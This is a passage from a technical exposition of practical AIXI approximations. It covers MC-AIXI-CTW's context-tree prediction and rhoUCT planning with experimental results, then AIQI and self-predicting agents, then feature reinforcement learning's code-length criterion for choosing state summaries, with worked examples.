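The tree that uses the context contributes 18 of the 21 parts, so it has 6/7 of the weight. Appending a 1 and repeating the calculation gives 33/512. Dividing this by 21/256 gives the probability that the next bit is a 1, which is 11/14, or about 0.79. This is the weighted average of the two trees' predictions, which are 1/2 without the context and 5/6 with it.

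### Actions and percepts as bits

To use this for an agent, the builder encodes each action, observation and reward in a fixed number of bits. When the agent acts, it appends the action's bits to the history without changing any counts. The trees can therefore use actions as context for predicting the next percept, but they never predict the actions themselves. The universal mixture also takes actions as given.

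A reward bit may follow different rules from an observation bit, so Veness and colleagues gave each position in the percept its own full tree. The tree for position $i$ has depth $D+i-1$. The extra $i-1$ levels cover the percept's earlier bits, so every tree uses the same $D$ bits of older history. In tic-tac-toe, where an observation takes 18 bits and a reward 3, the agent keeps 21 trees.

The agent predicts well if the environment's rules stay fixed and depend only on the recent history that the trees can cover. The bound on the total squared error of its predictions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, but it also grows with the number of leaves in the true tree. Over a million cycles with one-bit percepts, the total error is at most about 1,000 if the true tree has 100 leaves. With 100,000 leaves, the bound is about 470,000, or 0.47 per cycle, which guarantees very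 little.

### Sampling futures

Even with this simpler mixture, the agent cannot run expectimax. Tic-tac-toe has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so a 9-step search has more than $10^{47}$ branches. Veness and colleagues therefore adapted UCT, a search method from 2006 that many Go programs used at the time. Their version, ρUCT, works with histories instead of states. It builds a search tree from the current history by repeating four steps until time runs out.

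1. At each history already in the search tree, choose an action by the rule below and sample the next percept from the context trees.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. From there, choose actions at random and keep sampling percepts until the simulated future is $m$ steps long.
4. Update the average reward of every history and action on the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. It can stop after any number of simulations.

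The rule in step 1 has to divide the simulations between promising actions and those it has hardly tried. It first tries every action once. After that, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat V(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}},$$

where $\hat V(a)$ is the average reward after action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $T$ counts the visits to this history, $T_a$ counts how often the search chose $a$ there, and the builder chooses the constant $C$. Suppose the search has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.4. With $C=0.5$, the scores are 0.71 and 0.74, so the search tries the second action again. With $C=0.25$, they are 0.66 and 0.57, and it stays with the first. A small $C$ thus produces a deep, narrow search tree and a large one a shallow, bushy tree.

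During a simulation, the context trees update on sampled percepts just as they would on real ones. The agent can therefore value actions that gather information, as AIXI does. After each simulation, the agent goes back through the sampled bits and reverses every update. The reversal takes about as long as the simulation, and their combined time does not grow with how long the agent has been running.

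With a suitable $C$, the estimates converge to the $m$-step expectimax values in the learned model as the number of simulations grows, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero. The values in the learned model may differ from those in the real environment. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if its lifetime and planning horizon are long enough and no mistake is irreversible. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, because the theorem they rely on covers countable classes of models and their class is uncountable.

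In practice the agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it undervalues information that would help it later. Veness and colleagues made it act at random some of the time, less often as the run went on. In tic-tac-toe, half of its actions were still random after about 690,000 cycles.

### The experiments of 2010

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn with these random actions, then switched them off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. In most of the tasks, the agent cannot observe some important information.

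- In Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening them brings 10 and −100 respectively. Listening costs 1 and reveals the right side 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before it opens a door. The gold is worth 30.
- In the Cheese Maze, the agent senses only the walls around its square, and several squares look alike. In the 1D maze and the 4×4 grid, all squares look the same.
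- In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with it.
- In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. In tic-tac-toe, it plays at random.

The table lists the resources the agent needed for nearly optimal play. The second column gives the depth $D$ in cycles instead of bits. The last column gives the result of a simpler planner, which compares the currently available actions by simulating random behaviour after each.

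| Task | Cycles within reach | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 10.7 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 8.7 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 8.7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 7.4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
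| 4×4 grid | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.6 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5.3 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.056, which the agent reached without being told the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. The scissors rounds last three rounds on average and break even, so the agent gains one point every four rounds, which matches its score of 0.25. In Tiger, the best strategy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead, which earns about 1.08, so the agent's 1.12 must include some luck.

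The simpler planner did almost as well on six of the eight tasks. Veness and colleagues concluded that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning on their modest tasks. Extended Tiger is the exception because the agent must listen, stand up and open the right door in that order, and random actions rarely produce that sequence.

They also ran two rival agents that learn from histories. U-Tree, from 1996, splits its contexts when a statistical test finds a difference in future reward. Active-LZ builds its contexts with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where they could run. U-Tree was slow, completing only 50,000 cycles in up to two days of training, and it has no performance guarantee. Active-LZ could not play tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle. In the earlier, shorter paper *Reinforcement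 Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) reported that their agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while Active-LZ was still below optimal after 100 million. On small tasks, however, MC-AIXI-CTW uses more computation per decision than its rivals, because they look up stored values instead of searching.

The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent perceives only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill is active. With a depth of 96 bits, a horizon of 4 steps and 500 simulations per decision, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. Its score kept rising with more experience and simulations, but the optimal score is unknown. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Veness and colleagues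 also noted that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although the rules they list give no reward for catching one.

### How the agent fails

The agent may need a fact from further back than the trees cover. A cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover fewer than four cycles. This may explain the behaviour in corridors, where the last few percepts look the same whichever way the agent came from. The typical sign of this problem is that prediction errors stop falling while still large. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, it contains no good model, and the builder can check whether a greater $D$ helps.

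Greater depth creates another problem, because a context tree can reach an old bit only after splitting on all the more recent ones. If ten irrelevant random bits separate the agent from the bit it needs, the tree requires 1,024 copies of the same distinction and must learn each one separately, so its predictions improve extremely slowly. Large observations make this much worse, and Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

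When the search is too shallow, the predictions are good but the reward is still low. To detect this, the builder can keep the learned model fixed and increase the number of simulations, as Veness and colleagues did. If the reward rises, the search was using too few simulations. More simulations do not help if the reward lies more than $m$ steps away, so the builder should also try a longer horizon.

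Too little exploration is harder to notice because, as with AIXI, the agent's predictions can stay wrong for actions it has stopped trying. Forcing the agent to act randomly for a while will reveal these errors, but doing so is dangerous in an environment with traps.

### Adding knowledge

A builder who already has a model of the environment can mix it with the context trees. A bad model does little harm, as when a builder averages two distributions for Levin search. If the model and the trees start with equal weights, the mixture's total code length for the agent's whole life is at most one bit longer than that of the trees alone.

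Veness and colleagues suggested that the trees could also split on predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the history, instead of recent bits. A predicate such as "has the number of infections risen for three days?" can use information from far back without the tree having to split on everything in between. The recursion still works because it only requires each node to divide the data in two.

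Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). They wrote the predicates in a formal logic, and the agent evaluates them using a stored set of facts and rules, to which the builder can add background knowledge. The answers form a state, and the context trees predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.

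Because a large set of predicates would make the trees too deep, the agent first selects the useful ones. For each possible reward, it labels every combination of state and action according to whether the odds of that reward exceed a threshold. It then drops predicates that don't affect the labels. Which predicates remain depends on their order, so the agent repeats the process on random subsets and keeps the predicates that remain often enough. Rare rewards can have a lower threshold so that the selection doesn't ignore them.

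The agent selects predicates only by how well they predict the immediate reward. If two corridors look alike and only one leads to food, a predicate that tells them apart may not help predict the next reward, so the agent could discard it and be unable to plan the route. Yang-Zhao and colleagues accept a related trade-off when they stop rewarding state sequences that are easy to predict. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks and presented this as evidence that the method is practical, but they still regarded a good practical approximation of AIXI as an open problem.

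### Agents that predict their own behaviour

The random actions at the end of each simulation poorly predict what the agent will do. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a second predictor on the actions the search had chosen and used its predictions in place of the random actions. This clearly improved the agent's play in the Cheese Maze.

Self-AIXI uses such a self-model instead of planning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that this may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to learn how its environment works, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out.

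This matters for the proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper replaces them by making the agent choose a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent's value then eventually comes within ε of the optimum and stays there, where ε depends on how often the agent explores. The proof still requires the agent's mixtures to include the true environment and the agent's own policy.

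Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their actions and percepts with a single shared model. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an exact copy of itself, the agent predicts that the copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates.

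### Predicting returns without a model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes AIQI, an agent that predicts returns instead of percepts. It takes the action with the highest expected return but occasionally acts at random.

The agent learns the return of an action only after the horizon of $H$ steps has passed. AIQI therefore uses $N$ predictors in turn, with $N$ at least $H$. Each predicts only at every $N$th step, by which time the return from its previous turn is known. AIQI also rounds returns down to one of $M$ levels, so each predictor has only $M$ possible values to predict.

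If the mixtures contain the correct predictor of the agent's own returns, AIQI eventually comes within ε of the optimum with probability 1. The theorem gives settings that are sufficient for this, but no bound on how long it takes. For a discount of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, these settings include a horizon of 917 steps, 1,307 predictors, 10,000 levels of return and random actions at most once in 10,000 steps.

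The experiments used much smaller values. AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns, had at most 12 predictors and 13 return levels. AIQI-CTW and MC-AIXI-CTW were both tested on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. On the grid, AIQI-CTW calculated 52 probabilities per decision, one for each combination of action and return level, while MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 40 futures of 12 steps. Over eight runs per task, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time.

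The comparison favours AIQI-CTW in one respect, because its speed let it gather more experience. It ran for 100,000 cycles, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW, which had needed five million to play Kuhn poker well in 2010. The grid search also used 40 simulations instead of the original 500. According to the paper, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation. The result therefore supports AIQI-CTW where experience is easy to gather, as in a simulator, but is weaker evidence for settings where it is hard to gather.

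AIQI also has a weakness that an agent with a model of the environment could avoid. Suppose AIQI learns by watching another policy in episodes of three steps. Choosing action 1 three times earns a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. The other policy completes the sequence in only 10% of the episodes it starts with action 1, so its average reward in those episodes is 0.1. AIQI learns these averages and therefore prefers to start with a different action. An agent that had learned the rules of the environment from the same data could work out that choosing action 1 three times is best.

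## Choosing a summary of the history by code length: feature reinforcement learning

MC-AIXI-CTW searches through possible futures before every action. If it could replace each history with one of a few states, it could plan with a small table instead, as in any Markov decision process. In most applications, a person chooses these states. Hutter (2009) proposed in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that the agent choose them itself from experience.

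A feature map Φ turns the history $h_t$ into a state $s_t=\Phi(h_t)$ and leaves the actions and rewards unchanged. The map is good if the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards looks like it was generated by an MDP. Hutter (2014) later relaxed this requirement in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*.

### Summaries that keep what matters

In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the current position is a sufficient summary. In classical mechanics, the summary needs the last two observations, because the objects' positions at two consecutive moments also give their velocities.

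A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with fixed but unknown chances of success, such as two treatments in a clinical trial. The order of the results does not matter, so counting the successes and failures of each treatment is enough. After 100 patients there are about $1.6\times10^{60}$ possible records but only 176,851 possible sets of counts. However, the total grows with every patient, so no set of counts occurs twice. A summary can therefore be sufficient but unsuitable for learning from repeated visits to the same state.

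In a POMDP, the belief vector, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the history, is a sufficient summary. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so a map to finitely many states usually has to round them. In the Tiger game, an agent that opens a door as soon as one side is two reports ahead needs only five states, one for each possible lead from −2 to 2. At a lead of 0, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. If one side leads by 1, the tiger is 85% likely to be there, and if it leads by 2, about 97% likely.

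The complete history is always a sufficient summary, but it never repeats, so a useful map keeps only some of the information in the history.

Such a map can discard details needed to predict the next observation. A robot with a camera, for example, cannot predict every pixel and does not need to. Which details matter depends on the task. Hutter notes that small differences between images are irrelevant when driving a car but decisive when buying a painting that may be a copy. He therefore needed a criterion that uses the rewards to measure relevance, without knowledge of the particular task.

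### The code length of an independent sequence

The criterion is the number of bits needed to write down the states and rewards. An efficient code uses about $-\log p$ bits for a symbol with probability $p$, where all logarithms in this section have base 2.

Take a sequence of $n$ independent symbols from an alphabet of $m$, in which symbol $i$ occurs $n_i$ times. If the code uses the observed frequencies $n_i/n$ as probabilities, the sequence takes $nH$ bits, where

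$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_i}{n}\log\frac{n_i}{n}$$

is the entropy, the average number of bits per symbol.

To decode the sequence, one also needs the frequencies. A sample of $n$ symbols determines each frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and an error of that size lengthens the code by only a constant number of bits. Writing a frequency to this accuracy takes about $\log\sqrt n=\tfrac12\log n$ bits. Since the frequencies add up to 1, only $m-1$ of them are needed. Apart from a constant, the total is

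$$\mathrm{CL}=nH+\frac{m-1}{2}\log n.$$

For 100 bits of which 90 are zeros, the code length is about 46.9 bits for the sequence plus 3.3 for the frequency. If half of the bits are zeros, the total is 103.3 bits, slightly more than the 100 needed to copy the sequence directly.

Hutter shows that three other ways of coding the sequence give the same formula up to a constant. One of them predicts each symbol from the counts so far, as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator does in context tree weighting.

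### The cost of a map

If the states come from an MDP, the states that follow a particular state $s$ and action $a$ form an independent sequence. One can therefore code each of these sequences separately and add up the lengths. Let $\mathbf n_{sa}$ be the list of how often each state followed $s$ and $a$. The code length of all the states, given the actions, is

$$\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{CL}(\mathbf n_{sa}).$$

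The rewards get the same treatment. For every combination of state, action and next state, $\mathbf n_{sas'}$ lists how often each reward occurred, so

$$\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})=\sum_{s,a,s'}\mathrm{CL}(\mathbf n_{sas'}).$$

The cost of a map is the sum of these two lengths and a penalty for the map itself:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h_n)=\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi).$$

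The agent looks for the map with the lowest cost. The penalty $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$ is typically the length of a description of Φ. The agent uses it to choose between maps that agree on the history so far but would treat later histories differently. A builder who considers only a small class of simple maps can leave the penalty out.

Minimizing this code length discourages maps whose states are not Markov. If the next state depends on something the map has dropped, the code treats a sequence that has a pattern as independent and uses more bits than necessary. A finer map may avoid the extra bits, but it needs more frequencies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards, there are 360 free frequencies for the states and 400 for the rewards.

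Both code lengths are needed, because minimizing the state code length alone would always favor the useless map that sends every history to the same state. Under this map, the state sequence takes no bits to encode, but the rewards can take many, because their code cannot use any pattern that connects them to the past.

At the other extreme, the identity map makes every history a separate state. If the cost counted only the rewards, it would never penalize a finer map, since more detailed states can only help to predict rewards that have already occurred. The state code is supposed to prevent this, but as Hutter notes, coding by frequencies fails when no state repeats. Taken literally, the formula gives the identity map a code length of zero, because each sequence has one symbol, with entropy 0, and $\log 1=0$, so the entire cost lies in the constants that the formula omits. A code that predicts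 each symbol from earlier counts avoids this problem, because it uses $\log m$ bits for the first of $m$ possible symbols.

### A worked example

Hutter illustrates the criterion with an environment that has only one action. Each observation $o_t$ is the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is $r_t=2o_{t-1}+o_t$. Each reward from 0 to 3 corresponds to a different pair of consecutive flips.

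The candidate maps keep the last $k$ observations. For simplicity, the reward code depends only on the new state, and the maps have no penalty of their own. The formulas assume that every state occurs equally often.

| $k$ | States | Code for the states | Code for the rewards | Total at $n=16$ | Total at $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $2n+\tfrac32\log n$ | 38 | 210 |
| 1 | 2 | $n+\log\tfrac n2$ | $n+3\log\tfrac n2$ | 44 | 223 |
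| 2 | 4 | $n+6\log\tfrac n4$ | $6\log\tfrac n4$ | 40 | 156 |
| 3 | 8 | $n+28\log\tfrac n8$ | $12\log\tfrac n8$ | 56 | 246 |

With $k=0$, the four rewards seem equally likely at every step, so each takes 2 bits. With $k=1$, the state narrows the reward to two possibilities, which saves one bit per step, but the state now takes one bit. The total is slightly higher than for $k=0$ because there are more frequencies to write down.

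With $k=2$, each new state still takes one bit, for the new coin flip, but the state determines the reward, so the code needs about one bit per step instead of two. With $k=3$, the predictions are no better than with $k=2$. Each of the eight states has 7 free frequencies for the next state and 3 for the reward. Each frequency takes $\tfrac12\log\tfrac n8$ bits, so all 80 take $40\log\tfrac n8$ bits.

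The map with $k=2$ is correct, but with 16 observations the one-state map has a shorter code length. According to the formulas, the correct map has the shorter code length from 25 observations onward. The criterion thus selects a crude map at first and a more detailed one once better prediction saves more bits than it takes to encode the extra frequencies.

The crossover depends on the code. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008), an earlier version of the proposal, gives a formula that counts only the frequencies of symbols that occur, although its example counts all of them. Under that formula, the correct map would already have the shorter code at $n=16$, with 20 bits against 38. But a decoder would also need to know which symbols occur. The 2009 paper adds one bit per possible symbol for this information, which makes the one-state map's code shorter again, with 43 bits against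 52.

The formulas are also unreliable when there are almost as many states as observations. For $k=4$ and $n=16$, they give 16 bits, less than any total in the table, because each of the 16 states occurs about once. Coding each symbol from earlier counts, with 1/2 added to every count, takes about 37, 46, 48, 75 and 96 bits for $k=0$ to $4$. At $n=100$, this code takes about 209 bits for the one-state map and 161 for the correct one. So the example's conclusion holds, but a search over maps should either use a code that keeps the constants or exclude maps with too many states.

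### Coding only the rewards

The minimum description length principle selects the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. The comparison is fair because every model has to describe the same data. Hutter was inspired by this principle but admits that his cost is not a description length of the usual kind. The states are not data but the output of a map Φ, so the costs of two maps are the lengths of codes for different sequences. The penalty for Φ is also not needed for decoding, since the states and rewards can be recovered from the code without Φ.

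Hutter suggested viewing the cost as the length of a code for the rewards alone, with the states as an intermediate step. Such a code is wasteful because it also encodes the state sequence, when only the rewards are needed. He expected this to penalise maps with many states too heavily, and proposed an improved cost that sums out the states.

Let $T^{a}_{ss'}$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, and $R^{ar}_{ss'}$ the probability of reward $r$ on the way. The probability of the rewards, given the actions, is a sum over every state sequence that could have produced them:

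$$P(r_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{s_{1:n}}\prod_{t=1}^{n}T^{a_{t-1}}_{s_{t-1}s_t}\,R^{a_{t-1}r_t}_{s_{t-1}s_t}.$$

With 10 states and 10,000 steps, the sum has $10^{10{,}000}$ terms. It can be calculated as a product of matrices, which takes about $m^2n$ operations for $m$ states, or a million in this case. The improved cost is then

$$\mathrm{ICost}(\Phi\mid h_n)=-\log P(r_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\tfrac12M\log n+\mathrm{CL}(\Phi),$$

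where $M$ is the number of free frequencies. Hutter gives this number as $m(m-1)|A|(|R|-1)$ for $|A|$ actions and $|R|$ rewards, but that is zero for a one-state map, whose reward frequencies also have to be written down. Counting every free frequency gives $m|A|(m|R|-1)$.

The observations now affect the cost only through the estimates of $T$ and $R$, which come from the states the map produced. In the coin example, the improved cost hardly changes the comparison, because the rewards reveal the flips anyway. The improved cost makes a difference when the states contain information that the rewards do not reveal.

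One could go further and code only the discounted sums of rewards, since these determine which action is best. Hutter rejected this because the methods he uses for learning and exploring an MDP need the individual rewards. He left open whether the improved cost is the right criterion.

### What the consistency theorems guarantee

Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, proved that such criteria eventually select a good map under certain conditions. Their main theorem is about predicting a sequence without actions. It assumes that

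- there are finitely many candidate maps, each of which a finite-state machine can compute by updating its state after every symbol,
- these machines have bounded memory, meaning that some fixed number of recent symbols determines the state,
- a machine of the same kind generates the data, and it can get from any of its states to any other,
- some candidate map leads to the best possible model,
- the penalty for the number of states grows more slowly than the length $n$ of the data.

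Then, with probability 1, there is a time after which the lowest-cost map always leads to the best model, meaning that the map's estimated probabilities converge to the model's.

The proof uses the fact that a map that predicts worse in the long run has a code that is longer by some fixed amount per symbol, so the gap grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually exceeds any difference between the penalties. For example, if the better map saves 0.01 bits per symbol but has a penalty that is larger by $100\log n$ bits, its total length becomes the smaller one after about 174,000 symbols. The theorem gives no general bound on how long this takes, since the saving depends on the unknown source.

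When there are infinitely many candidate maps, Hutter and Sunehag also require that only finitely many maps have any given number of states, and that the penalty grow fast enough to rule out maps with more states than necessary. They conjecture that the usual penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ per frequency is sufficient.

They extend the result to the improved cost, first for predicting one sequence with the help of another and then for an agent that acts. For the agent, the rewards are the sequence to predict, and the actions and observations are the sequence that helps predict it. The environment must again come from a bounded-memory machine, and the frequency of each action in each of that machine's states must converge.

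Many agents will not meet these conditions. The five-state summary for Tiger has unbounded memory, because reports can alternate between left and right for any length of time without revealing the lead before they began. An environment with a trap fails the requirement that every state remain reachable. The condition on the actions is also hard for a learning agent to meet, because it changes its behaviour whenever it changes its map. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) acknowledge that they cannot guarantee such conditions for their own agent, because its policy keeps changing.

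### Too many states, or too few

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, object that the original cost can favour maps much larger than necessary, because it includes the bits needed to predict features that are irrelevant to the value of any action. This is most likely when the observations can be recovered from the states. Daswani and colleagues note that this is possible for any context tree that keeps at least the latest observation. The cost then measures how well the map predicts all the observations, whether or not they matter.

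Adding a lamp to the coin example shows how this happens. The lamp repeats the pattern 00010111 forever and does not affect the rewards. Its last three signals determine the next one, but after any two signals, 0 and 1 are equally common. Suppose each candidate map keeps the last $k$ observations of both the coin and the lamp. After 100,000 steps, the map with $k=2$ has 16 states and a code length of about 201,800 bits. The map with $k=3$ has 64 states but a code length of only about 122,400 bits, because it no longer needs a bit per step for the lamp. Its code is shorter even though the additional states do not increase the agent's reward.

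A map that keeps the last two coin flips and ignores the lamp has four states and a code length of about 100,200 bits. If the candidates include this map, it is the best of them, so the objection depends on the class of maps. The improved cost avoids the problem even without this map. The maps with $k=2$ and $k=3$ predict the rewards equally well, so the one with fewer frequencies has the lower improved cost.

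Minimizing the original cost can also select a map with too few states. Hutter and Sunehag warn of this risk for maps from which the observations cannot be recovered. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin at each step, then names a side and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It needs to keep the latest observation. But if it has guessed at random for 1,000 steps, the one-state map has a cost of about 1,009 bits, nearly all of them for the rewards, while the map that keeps the latest observation has a cost of about 1,044. The larger map predicts the rewards perfectly, but encoding its states takes as many bits as it saves on the rewards, and it has more frequencies to encode.

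More data of this kind does not help, because the gap keeps growing slowly, and good play widens it further. If the agent names the right side 1,000 times in a row, every reward is 1, and the one-state map has a code length of about 9 bits, compared with 1,025. An agent with the one-state map can only guess, so it earns half of the available reward.

The improved cost leads to the same mistake. Summing out the states removes the information about the coin, so the rewards look just as random under the two-state map as under the one-state map. Hutter and Sunehag note that the selected map is guaranteed to use the observations only if they reduce the entropy rate, the long-run average number of bits per reward. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees the correct model of the reward sequence but not the best actions.

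Hutter argued that the map with the lowest cost should keep all the information relevant to predicting rewards and nothing else, but these examples show that it does not always do so. A builder can prevent the mistake with the coin by admitting only maps that preserve the observations, but minimizing the original cost may then give a map with too many states, as with the lamp. Daswani and colleagues instead judge a map by how well it predicts the return, which is closer to what the agent needs to choose actions.

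### States made of several features

A map to unstructured states becomes impractical when the agent has to keep track of several things at once, because the number of states is the product of the numbers of possibilities for each. *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) extends the method to states that consist of several features. A dynamic Bayesian network specifies each feature's parents, which are the features of the previous state that influence it. Given the previous state and the action, the new features are independent of one another.

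His example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world with two rooms. The robot can clean the room it is in, move to the other room or do nothing, and a room is dirty again three days after its last cleaning. The state is the robot's location and the number of days since it last cleaned each room, up to 3. Recording only whether each room is clean would not be enough, because the robot cannot see the other room.

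This gives $2\cdot4\cdot4=32$ states. An unstructured model with three actions has $32\cdot3\cdot31=2{,}976$ free frequencies for the next state. In the network, the number of days for a room depends only on its previous value, the robot's location and the action, so each room has $4\cdot2\cdot3\cdot3=72$ frequencies. The location adds another 6, for a total of 150. Each frequency adds half a logarithm to the code length, so the structured model's code becomes the shorter one with far less data.

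The cost has the same form as before, with a separate code for each feature given its parents. The rewards are harder to handle because Hutter assumes that the total reward is a sum of contributions from the features, but the agent observes only the total. It has to estimate all the contributions together. If it instead estimated each one by averaging the rewards that occur with that feature value, a reward that is always 1 would give each of the $m$ features a contribution of 1, and the predicted total would be $m$. Hutter fits the contributions by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and the length of the code for the rewards grows with the logarithm of that sum.

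For every candidate set of features, the agent also has to find each feature's parents. With 20 binary features, each has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of parents. Allowing at most three parents per feature reduces this to 1,351. Hutter argues that such a limit does little harm, because each additional binary parent doubles the number of frequencies, and a network that minimizes code length can usually have only about $\log n$ parents per feature. Daswani and colleagues report that finding the best network is NP-complete in general. Restrictions can make the search manageable, but they still consider it a problem that the agent must repeat it for every map it tries.

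Planning with the network is also difficult. Twenty binary features give about a million states, few enough for a table of values, but 100 features give about $10^{30}$. The optimal values generally do not separate by feature, even when the transitions and rewards do. Hutter therefore suggests approximating the value, like the reward, by a sum of contributions from the features. Adding connections to the network can improve this approximation, but the code-length criterion does not reflect this improvement because it measures only how well the model predicts states and rewards. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2021), the second part of the work begun in 2009, presents the structured method again and compares it with POMDPs.

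## Finding the summary and acting on it: algorithms and experiments

The code-length criterion ranks feature maps, but an agent first needs candidate maps and a history to score them on. It gets the history only by acting, and it can't choose its actions well until it has a map. *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) presents and tests the first agent that collects a history, finds a map and acts on it. Later papers call this agent CTΦMDP.

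1. Take 5,000 random actions and record the history.
2. Search for a map with a low cost on this history.
3. Use the map to turn the history into a sequence of states, and estimate the MDP's transition probabilities and rewards from it.
4. Solve the Bellman equations for this MDP to get a value for every state and action.
5. Act on these values, and correct them after every step.
6. Add the new experience to the history and, if time allows, return to step 2.

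In the experiments, the agent searched for a map only once, whereas in Hutter's 2009 outline it tries one small change to the map in every cycle while it waits for the next percept.

### Why the agent cannot score every tree

The candidate maps are context trees that look back through whole observations and actions instead of single bits. The root splits on the latest observation, the next level on the action before it, and so on. If $K(d)$ is the number of trees of depth at most $d$, then

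$$K(d+2)=\big(K(d)^{|A|}+1\big)^{|O|}+1,\qquad K(0)=1,$$

for $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations. A tree is either a single leaf, which accounts for the final 1, or it has one branch for each observation. Each branch likewise either stops or splits into one smaller tree for each action.

With two actions and two observations, there are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 677 of depth at most 4 and about $2.1\times10^{11}$ of depth at most 6. Trees of depth 6 cover only the last three observations and actions, but a computer that scores a million trees a second would take 2.4 days to score all those of depth at most 6. For depth 8 it would take about $6\times10^{31}$ years. The Cheese Maze has four actions and six observations, so it has about $3\times10^{43}$ trees of depth at most 4.

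Context tree weighting averages exactly over even more trees, which is possible only because each node's contribution depends solely on the symbols that occurred in that node's context. The cost of a feature map lacks this property because splitting one state also changes the possible next states of the others, so the agent has to score each tree as a whole.

### Splitting, merging and accepting worse maps

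Hutter proposed a random search through neighbouring maps. At each step, the search picks a state at random and either splits it by looking one symbol further back or merges it with its siblings. If the new map has a lower cost, the search keeps it. If the cost is $c$ bits higher, the search keeps the new map with probability $2^{-c}$, so it accepts a 1-bit increase half the time and a 10-bit increase about once in a thousand attempts. If it never accepted an increase, the search would stop at the first map that no single split or merge improves.

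Simulated annealing adjusts this tolerance with a temperature $T$, and accepts an increase of $c$ with probability $e^{-c/T}$. The usual method lowers the temperature gradually, so that the search explores widely at first and then settles, but a builder rarely knows how fast to lower it.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided this choice with parallel tempering, which runs several searches at different fixed temperatures. They used ten temperatures, from about 1.2 to 12.3 for a history of 5,000 steps. The coldest search accepts an increase of 5 about 2% of the time, and the hottest about 67%. The full acceptance rule also corrects for splits and merges that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. In about 30% of the rounds, two searches with neighbouring temperatures may exchange their trees. They always do if the hotter search has the better tree, so good trees move to the colder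 searches for refinement.

Ten searches of 100 rounds score only about 1,000 trees in total, so the result depends heavily on which trees they propose. Nguyen and colleagues added three rules to improve the proposals.

- The search never splits a state that does not occur in the history.
- It never undoes a split that lowered the cost.
- It copies such a split into the trees at the other temperatures.

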